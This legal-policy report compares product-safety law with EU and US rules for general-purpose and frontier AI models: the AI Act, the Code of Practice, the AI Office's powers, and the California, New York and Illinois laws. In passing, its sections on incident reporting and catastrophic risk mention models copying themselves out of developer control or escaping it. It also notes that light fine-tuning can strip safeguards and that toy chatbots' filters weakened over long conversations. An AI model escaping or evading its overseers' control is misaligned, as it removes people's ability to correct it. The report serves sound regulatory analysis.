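# Oversight of general-purpose and frontier AI models before and after release: product-safety law, consumer protection and the evidence

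## How products are checked before and after sale, and what general-purpose AI changes

Product-safety law governs the goods that companies sell to the public. Some of its rules require the maker to test a product, document it or get a government's permission before selling it. After the sale, others require the maker to watch for accidents, take back faulty goods or pay the people those goods injured. This report covers both oversight before release and oversight after release, which lawyers call *ex ante* and *ex post* rules. Since 2023 legislators, and more recently courts, have been working out how both kinds of rule should apply to general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

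### Five tools, from before sale to after harm

Approval is the strictest tool. A company may not sell the product until a government agency has reviewed the evidence and approved it. New prescription drugs in the United States need this approval, and the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* describes the process. The company runs trials on growing numbers of people and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency then assesses whether the drug is safe and effective "in its proposed use", whether the label is right, and whether the factory can make the drug reliably. The FDA approves the drug only for a stated condition in a stated group of patients.

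A toaster gets a lighter check, in which its maker certifies that it meets requirements set by others and no official examines it before sale. In the European Union, makers show this through a conformity assessment, and for riskier products an outside body may have to take part. Ultimate Products' *EC Declaration of Conformity* for a Salter digital toaster lists four EU laws, on electrical safety, electromagnetic interference, hazardous substances and energy use, along with technical standards the company applied. The manufacturer takes "sole responsibility" for the declaration. This kind of check depends on someone having already written down what a safe toaster is, in enough detail for a laboratory to test.

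Once people are using a product, monitoring and incident reporting begin. Drug makers must report adverse events to the FDA, and doctors and patients may do so too. For cars in the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects complaints from owners. To decide whether to investigate, its staff weigh the number and severity of the reports against how many of the vehicles the maker built and how long they have been on the road. No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation, according to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*, a booklet for car owners. Ten brake failures in a thousand cars suggest a defect more strongly than ten in a million, so investigators need to know how many products are in use as well as how many have failed.

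If a defect turns up after sale, the product can be recalled. In a car recall, the maker must notify owners and then repair the car, replace it or refund the price, at no charge. Makers start most recalls before NHTSA steps in. By the agency's count, recalls since 1966 have covered more than 390 million vehicles. Owners do not always respond, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* gives a completion rate of 67% for American vehicle recalls between 2010 and 2014. Withdrawal, a related step, stops further supply but does not deal with units people already have.

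Liability comes last, after someone has suffered harm. If a toaster burns down a kitchen, the owner can sue. Under strict liability, the owner must prove that the toaster was defective and caused the fire, but not that the maker was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends this rule to the makers of software and of defective components. Consumer-protection agencies can also act against unfair or deceptive selling. In March 2026, two US senators asked one such agency, the Federal Trade Commission, to investigate whether Mattel and other companies were deceptively marketing AI toys to parents, as Senator Tammy Duckworth's office reported in *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026).

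Hardly any regime relies on a single tool. The FDA oversees a drug for as long as it is on the market and can order further studies after approving it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but NHTSA also checks them. According to its *OVSC Mission*, the agency buys new cars from dealers and pays independent laboratories to test them, and a failure can lead to a recall.

Governments can also choose different mixes of checks before and after sale for the same product. Many countries follow rules from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, under which an authority approves each type of car before sale. The American Automotive Policy Council, an industry group, calls that approach "verify-but-trust" and the American one "trust-but verify". The council favours the American approach and argues that many carmakers find it harder to satisfy. The mix can also change over time.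 The first federal drug law, in 1906, let American companies sell medicines without showing that they were safe or effective. Congress required proof of safety from 1938 and proof of effectiveness from 1962, after the tranquilliser thalidomide had caused deaths and birth defects in Europe. Governments therefore have to decide how much checking to do before and after sale, and what evidence to use at each point.

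### What a general-purpose model is, and how it reaches people

A modern AI model is a program that has learned patterns from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Its developer first trains it on a vast amount of text, images or sound, then refines it for particular kinds of work. This process produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to a user's input.

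Older models did one job each, and a new task needed a new model and new training examples. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) mentions a brain-tumour detector whose accuracy dropped markedly on scans from a different medical centre. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The EU's AI Act, the main European law on the subject, defines such a model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its developer supplies it.

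A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Since "most capable" is hard to define in a statute, legislators instead use the computing power that went into training, the developer's revenue, or measured ability. The AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 computing operations. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) points out that developers know when they have crossed it. Heavier duties follow for models that the law classes as posing systemic risk. Few developers build frontier models, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as estimated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

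The same report distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. People almost always use a system rather than a model directly, and much of the system's safety may depend on the parts around the model.

A developer can let others use its model by hosting it or by publishing its weights. With hosted access, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and customers send it requests through a programming interface (an API). The developer can change the model, restrict it or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, anyone can copy, alter and run the published weights. The developer cannot recall the copies, and misuse is harder to prevent and trace, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists among the safety report's findings.

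Several other companies may sit between a model's developer and its users. Teichmann separates the model's provider from fine-tuners, which train it further for a particular field; integrators (or downstream providers), which build it into a product and decide what the product is for; and deployers, such as hospitals or banks, which use the product in their work. One company can hold all of these roles. Chip makers, cloud companies and firms that collect and label data are upstream of the model. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) began with 36 model developers, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The number falls to 4,520 when organisations that seldom appear are excluded, and private deals are missing, so it is a rough guide to the supply chain's size.

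Suppose one developer trains a model and it ends up in a chatbot, a coding tool and a toy.

The chatbot has the shortest supply chain because the model's developer also builds the system and supplies it directly to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The developer writes the terms of use, runs the filters and can change the product quickly.

For the coding tool, the developer adds software that lets the model plan its work and take actions on a computer. Anthropic's Claude Code is one such tool. A business buys access for its programmers, and the programs they write with the tool go to the business's customers, who may never have heard of the model's developer. The developer's own staff can also use such a tool, possibly long before it goes on sale.

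The toy example involves the most parties. OpenAI supplied a model to the Singapore toymaker FoloToy, which used it in Kumma, a $99 teddy bear sold to parents for their children. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear gave details on how to find and light matches and talked in depth about sex. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). The suspension was something like a recall by the model's supplier, which is possible only when the supplier hosts the model and can cut off access.

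PIRG then looked at how easily a toymaker can get access to a model. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG went on to build a simulated teddy-bear chatbot on three of the platforms.

A year after the first tests, the group tested seven toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, whose maker had announced a "rigorous and detailed review" after the 2025 tests, again gave sexually explicit answers, and its filters weakened as the conversation went on. Correction after sale worked for one of these toys but not the other, and seven toys are too few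 to estimate how often it works.

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's then pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that Amazon had removed more of them and said that brands must get its approval before selling AI toys. California is going further, with a law that will soon ban sales of these toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

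### Four features that strain product law

General-purpose models have no single intended purpose. The FDA judges a drug for a proposed use, and a toaster standard can be written around one known use. The AI Act originally sorted AI by application, into categories ranging from minimal risk to prohibited, and Gstrein and colleagues observe that a model without a specific purpose is hard to place in any of them. Companies in the same supply chain can also state conflicting purposes. Child-safety groups found a plush bunny, sold for ages 3 and up, that could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13. It remains unclear what a developer should have to test before release if it cannot list the uses, and whether any test can stand in for the uses it did not foresee.

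General-purpose AI models also change after release. NHTSA can buy one car from a dealer and test it because that car represents the others of its type. A hosted model can behave differently next month under the same name, and a product can gain web access or the ability to run programs without any change to the model inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from refinement after the initial training and from giving models more computing power when they are used. With open weights, people outside the developer can make the changes. This raises the questions of how long a test result stays valid and which changes should require a new test.

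Responsibility for an AI product is spread across many companies. A company that uses the product may not know its risks, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; they may not realise that they have created a risk; or the risk may arise only when someone combines the parts. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out that changing supplier can be costly when an application is built around one model's quirks. PIRG's lead researcher, R.J. Cross, complains that AI companies "leave it up to unvetted third parties to make it safe". A toymaker might answer that it cannot inspect the model it rents. This leaves open which company in the chain can prevent a given harm, and whether the law's duties fall on that company.

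Harm may also come before any sale. A toaster on a laboratory bench endangers few people, but a model that can write programs and act on computers might do damage during testing or while its developer's staff use it for their own work. A thief who copied its weights could also use them before the launch. Most product duties in the EU apply from when a company first supplies a product to the market. US drug law applies earlier, since a company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people. Does oversight that begins at release come too late for AI, and if so, what earlier event could trigger it?

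### The evidence on timing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may impose rules that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed in the meantime.

Economic theory can identify the conditions under which rules set in advance work better than the threat of damages, but it cannot establish whether AI meets them. The evidence on drugs and medical devices covers decades of real outcomes, but for products with a stated use and, mostly, a stable design. Tests of AI models are more directly relevant, though they show only what a model did under test conditions, which may differ from what it does in use.

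Incidents are real failures, but the public learns only of those that someone noticed and disclosed, and seldom knows how many uses went well for each one that went wrong. Government reviews of models before release are the closest thing to a test of an approval requirement, but governments have published little about them. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents and can establish who must pay, but this often happens years after the harm, and sometimes not at all if the parties settle. Consumer-protection cases show how far agencies can get with their existing powers, mainly against harms involving how a company sells its product or treats its customers.

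## The European Union's rules, from product-safety law to AI models

Ultimate Products signed the declaration for its Salter toaster as the last step of a procedure that European lawmakers began to build in 1985 and put into its present form in 2008. Lawyers call this procedure the New Legislative Framework. Lawmakers later applied it almost unchanged to some AI systems, but they wrote separate rules for general-purpose models. These rules leave out the procedure's central step, the assessment that a product must pass before sale.

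### How the EU checks ordinary products

EU legislation sets only general safety requirements for products. The law on electrical goods, for example, requires that equipment not endanger people or property, but does not specify how thick the insulation must be. Engineers on the committees of European standards bodies, such as CEN and CENELEC, work out those details at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities must presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Manufacturers may use another method, but then they must prove that it meets the law.

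The maker next carries out the conformity assessment. For a toaster, it runs the tests and assembles the technical file alone. For many medical devices, it must bring in a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a national government. The maker then signs the declaration and prints the CE marking on the product. The marking is the maker's own statement that the product meets the law.

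After goods go on sale, national market surveillance authorities inspect them, demand the technical file and can order the maker to fix the product or take it back.

### High-risk AI systems follow the same steps

Under the *EU AI Act* (2024), an AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product that already needs an outside assessment under EU product law, such as some medical software, or a safety component of such a product. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, marking exams and border control.

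Articles 8 to 15 serve as the essential requirements for these systems. The provider must run a risk-management process that covers both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must examine its training data for errors and bias, write a technical file, and build in automatic logging. It must also give buyers instructions and make it possible for them to put a human in charge of the system. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must reach an "appropriate" level, which harmonised standards will have to define in numbers. Article 17 also requires a company-wide quality management system.

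Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own systems. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need assessment by a notified body unless the provider has applied harmonised standards in full. Where the AI is part of a regulated product, the AI check becomes part of that product's existing assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first one do not. This exception is the Act's main allowance for software that changes after sale.

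After a system is sold, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the national authority: 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, a provision with no equivalent in the rules for household appliances.

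Almost none of this applies yet. The standards were late, and many governments were late in setting up the authorities and testing bodies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, therefore moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 43, 72 and 73 are outside the postponed sections, but they concern only high-risk systems, which the postponed sections define, so in practice their application is delayed too.

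Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Selling a single unit before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same type. Such exemptions are common for machines but harder to apply to software that its seller updates every few weeks. They also give companies a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028.

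One of the Omnibus's new rules already applies. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general image generators as well as apps built for that purpose. A provider may not release a general image generator if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. The ban works much like a safety requirement, because the provider of a system with many uses has to consider this misuse before release and then correct failures that users report.

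### Separate rules for general-purpose models

For models with no stated purpose, lawmakers added Articles 51 to 56, which apply to the model itself, whatever anyone later builds with it.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for a general-purpose model at roughly 10^23 operations of training compute, for models that can generate language, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports. Anyone who supplies such a model in the EU must meet the duties in Article 53, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The provider must write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. It must also give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers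 of free and open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation or inform the companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, and a provider above it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Developers book their computing power well in advance, so a provider may have to notify the Commission during training, perhaps months before release.

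Article 55 adds heavier duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and the computers that hold it. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

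A company that changes someone else's model may become a model provider itself. Under the 2025 guidelines, this also depends on compute. The company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 10^25. Those duties cover only the modification. Compute is a convenient test because companies can measure it, but it is a poor guide to danger. A small amount of further training, far below the threshold, can remove a model's safeguards.

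### The Code of Practice

Articles 53 and 55 are short, and no harmonised standard yet fills in the details. For now, a voluntary Code of Practice supplies them in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

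A provider may point to the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but a recital in the Omnibus confirms that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Signing the Code therefore does not shift the burden of proof to the authorities, as following a harmonised standard does for the toaster maker. A signatory mostly gains goodwill. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information.

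The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It begins with a framework, a document explaining how the company will find, measure and limit such risks. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises the steps that follow. The company identifies the systemic risks, writes scenarios for how harm could come about, tests the model with at least state-of-the-art methods, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with risk tiers. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must hold the model back, or restrict or recall it if people already use it. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

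The framework also sets "trigger points" for lighter tests between the full ones. In the Code, these are points in a model's lifecycle that the company chooses in advance, such as a stage of training or a widening of access, although Kyrychenko and colleagues take them to be the Act's compute thresholds.

The company also writes the tiers and decides what counts as acceptable. This is the Code's biggest difference from product law, where a committee outside the maker's control decides how hot a toaster's casing may get. The AI Office reads the company's criteria and can object to them, but there is no agreed figure yet for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

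The results go into a model report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model reaches the market. A company acting in good faith may send it up to 15 working days late if it supplies an interim version. After release the company must gather feedback and information about breaches, give independent evaluators free access to the model, and update the report when its conclusions no longer hold.

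The Code specifies how many days "without undue delay" means for reporting serious incidents. Its deadlines match those of Article 73 for disrupted infrastructure (two days), deaths (10 days) and most other serious harm (15 days). It also gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights or a model copying itself out of the company's control.

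### What must happen before release

A model needs no certificate, CE marking or approval from the Commission, and no notified body examines it. Its developer can still have a good deal to do before launch, particularly if the model falls in the systemic-risk class.

| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 operations | Developers of systemic-risk models | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that the model will |
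| Appoint a representative in the EU | Most developers based outside it | Before release |
| Write documentation and publish the training summary | All, with exceptions for open-source models | By release, then keep up to date |
| Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Developers of systemic-risk models | Particularly before first release, and afterwards |
| Confirm the safety framework | Signatories of the safety chapter | At least two weeks before release |
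| Send the model report | Signatories of the safety chapter | By release, or up to 15 working days later with an interim report |

The developer carries out all of these steps, and none requires a reply. A company that has notified its model, tested it and sent its report may release it the same day, even if no EU official has read the report. This is closer to the American system for cars than to FDA approval of drugs, though carmakers at least certify against standards that a government agency has written.

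### What the AI Office can do, and when

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It alone supervises AI models, while national authorities supervise most AI systems. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) calls this arrangement "hybrid".

The Office's powers come in steps. It can require documents and information under Article 91, and evaluate the model, either itself or through independent experts, under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though a recall can do little about open weights. Before using the later powers, the Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's commitments legally binding.

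Article 101 enforces all of this with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model. This appears to be a mistake, because the Act's 1% ceiling is for misleading national authorities and notified bodies, while Article 101 applies the 3% ceiling to a model provider's refusals as well as its other breaches.

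The Commission added procedural detail in July with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Evaluators may demand the model's weights, its source code, the machines that run it, and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Office can use these powers before a model is released, but the law's text is less clear. The consolidated version, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows an evaluation when the documents obtained under Article 91 are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, or when the Office is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It does not mention unreleased models or require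 that the model be on sale.

The argument against the Office having power before a model's release rests on the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) illustrates from the recitals. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market. On a strict reading, then, an unreleased model has no provider to whom the Office could address a request.

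On the other side, the duty to notify can arise during training, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run. It would be odd if a company had duties during training but nobody could check whether it met them. This argument is more persuasive for a company that already supplies models in the EU and has notified the Commission of its next one than for a newcomer with nothing on sale. There is a related dispute, which matters for the incidents of 2026, about how far the Act applies to a developer's own testing and internal use.

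Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation comes closest to a power to stop a launch. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission may order interim measures that include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the company appears at first sight to have broken the Act. Companies can still launch a model without prior approval. A company could also challenge such an order in court, because the Commission made the regulation under provisions that let it arrange the details of evaluations and fine proceedings, and these arguably do not extend to keeping a product off the market.

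The AI Office has one formal role before sale. The Omnibus makes it responsible for the outside assessment of certain high-risk systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and it must delegate that work to notified bodies. Annex III requires outside assessment only for biometric systems, so few frontier developers are likely to need it.

### Staff and first requests

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives similar figures. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the Office was already adding 38 people, but the official described those posts as a proposal that depends on the 2027 budget. The official's account is probably safer to rely on because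 it includes the budget condition.

Even with the new posts, the Office would be small for the job. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, said about 35 people were working on enforcement and argued that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus has also given the Office more to do, including sole supervision of AI systems whose provider also developed the model. The Office gets outside help from a scientific panel of 60 experts, and from new channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced in August.

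The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the parallel rules for AI systems, a reply to a simple request is voluntary, though it must be truthful. Article 91, which covers models, has no separate category of voluntary requests, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

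The Commission sent requests, mostly about safety and copyright, to more than 30 companies it did not name, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relies on reporting by the news site Euractiv, describes two sets of letters. The larger set concerned copyright, and the smaller went to selected developers of advanced models, with questions about how they protect models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. Some developers got no letter because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

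These are sensible questions, and most concern what a company does over a model's whole life rather than on launch day. A request is only a preliminary step, however, and may not lead to a formal investigation.

### A recruitment tool built on a frontier model

Suppose a European software company (the "builder") takes a frontier model trained with 10^25 operations, fine-tunes it to rank job applicants, and sells the tool to employers.

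The builder first has to determine whether it has become a model provider. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token, a token being a piece of a word. If the model has 100 billion parameters and the builder trains it on 100 million tokens of old applications, the total is 6 × 10^11 × 10^8, or 6 × 10^19 operations. The one-third threshold is about 55,000 times higher. The model's original developer therefore remains its only provider and keeps all the duties of Articles 53 and 55.

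The builder is, however, the provider of an AI system, and recruitment is on the Annex III list. From 2 December 2027 the builder must meet Articles 8 to 17, assess its own compliance, sign a declaration, affix the CE marking and enter the tool in an EU database. If applicants or a regulator then found that the tool broke equality law by ranking women lower, the builder would normally have 15 days to report it. If the builder puts the tool on sale in mid-2027, none of these duties apply until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus leaves open whether moving to a newer version of the underlying model counts as such a change, and the answer may determine whether the duties apply to a product like this one at all.

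To complete its technical file, the builder needs information that only the developer has. Article 53 already entitles the builder to documentation, and signatories of the Code must supply updated information within 14 days of a request, as Kyrychenko and colleagues note. From December 2027, the amended Article 25 will also require a written agreement on the information and technical access the builder needs, with fines for violations. Suppliers of open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

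That rule leaves a gap when the builder instead starts from a finished chatbot and turns it into a recruitment tool. The chatbot's maker would normally have to provide documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, but not if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could be enough, and the builder would then have to meet the high-risk duties without that help.

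Employers who use the tool have their own duties from December 2027. They must follow its instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is being used. Until then, existing law on discrimination and data protection governs how employers treat applicants.

A national authority would supervise the builder. If the frontier developer sold the same recruitment tool under its own name, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the tool.

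### Is product safety the wrong template?

Some legal scholars think the EU was wrong to model the AI Act on product-safety law. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue that product-safety law suits hazards that engineers can specify and measure, while fundamental rights require judgement about particular people and circumstances. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, similarly finds that the Act stretches the logic of product safety into areas such as human rights, where conventional conformity checks may not work well.

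A laboratory can measure the voltage at which the toaster's insulation fails, but it can't test how much lower the recruitment tool may rank women before it breaks the law. A court would consider why the tool ranks them lower, whether the employer had a legitimate reason, and whether a fairer method was available. A standards committee could still set a numerical limit, but that would be a political decision, even if it looked like a technical one.

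Defenders can answer that nobody has to rely on the CE marking alone. Meeting a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the Act's own requirements, so an applicant can still sue for discrimination over a tool that met all of them. The Act may make such a suit easier, because the logs and technical files it requires are evidence that rejected applicants usually lack. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain these documents through the market surveillance authority. This answer is good on evidence, but defenders who give it concede most of the point, because other laws would be protecting the right and the Act would only be supplying documents.

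Margot Kaminski, another legal scholar, objects to risk regulation in general. She argues that it tends to be based on the assumption that a technology will be used, and to aim at making that use tolerable. She also argues that it favours harms that can be counted and offers little to the individuals who suffer them. This criticism applies only partly to the Act, which forbids some practices outright, including the sexual-image systems banned this month, and lets people complain to an authority or seek an explanation of certain decisions about them. The Act does not provide compensation, so people must seek it under other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive.

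A more practical objection concerns the supply chain. Product law developed around manufacturers who chose their parts and could have them tested in a laboratory. Graux and colleagues warn that the Act's division of duties between providers and deployers creates complex chains of responsibility that small companies may find hard to follow. The recruitment example supports their warning, because the duties fall mainly on the builder while much of the knowledge stays with the developer. Lawmakers have recognised the problem and improved the text of Article 25, but the exception for developers who forbid high-risk uses weakens it for the smaller companies that have the least power to negotiate.

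These criticisms are aimed mainly at the high-risk rules. The rules for models can be criticised for nearly the opposite reason: they contain no agreed measure of safety and no outside assessor whose consent the developer needs. They therefore lack the parts of product law that have made it effective for products such as toasters. Defenders of the rules would probably reply that nobody could write such a measure today, and that a certificate based on tests experts do not trust might do more harm than good, because customers and courts would rely on it. The strength of that reply depends on how well tests before release predict what a model does in use.

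### Does general product-safety law fill the gap?

A chatbot for the public is usually not a high-risk system, so the AI Act's requirements for such systems, in Articles 8 to 15, do not apply. Its provider must still tell users that they are talking to a machine and avoid the banned practices. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires companies to sell only safe consumer products and covers whatever more specific safety laws leave out. A recital of the AI Act describes the regulation as a "safety net" for AI systems related to products that are not high-risk.

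The regulation clearly covers physical goods with AI inside, such as a home robot, but it is uncertain whether it also covers standalone software. It defines a product as "any item" that consumers are likely to use, whether or not they pay for it, and includes items supplied as part of a service. It also requires companies to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". Both points support counting a chatbot app as a product.

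However, the definition does not include the word "software". The same lawmakers expressly listed software as a product when they revised the Product Liability Directive a year later, so they knew how to include it when they meant to. Several of the regulation's duties, such as marking the item with a batch number and the maker's address, also fit a physical object better than an app. On the text alone, a regulator could argue that this law allows it to recall a dangerous stand-alone chatbot, but the argument might fail.

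## United States legislation on frontier models

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so the American rules come from three states. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Like the EU's Code of Practice, these laws leave each developer to write its own safety rules. They also require the developer to publish those rules and let the state fine it for breaking them. Several proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a release.

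### Who the state laws cover

California wrote the definitions first, in *SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act (final text in New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The wording is so similar that *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) describes the three as apparently "an intentionally coordinated set".

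All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The total includes later fine-tuning, so improving an older model can make it a frontier model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to be that large. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties and the main penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with less revenue must still publish a basic report at release and report incidents.

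The laws address "catastrophic risk", which is much narrower than the risks that product-safety law covers. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover a toy that tells children where to find matches, even if thousands of children own one.

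### What a developer must do, and when

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risk from its own staff's use of the model. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

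Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" making a model available to others. The report must cover basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. There is no required waiting period between the report and the release. Giving outside testers temporary access to a model does not count as a release.

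While a model is still in internal use, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from that use, by default every three months. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York it needs the regulator's agreement to do so.

The laws also require developers to report a "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

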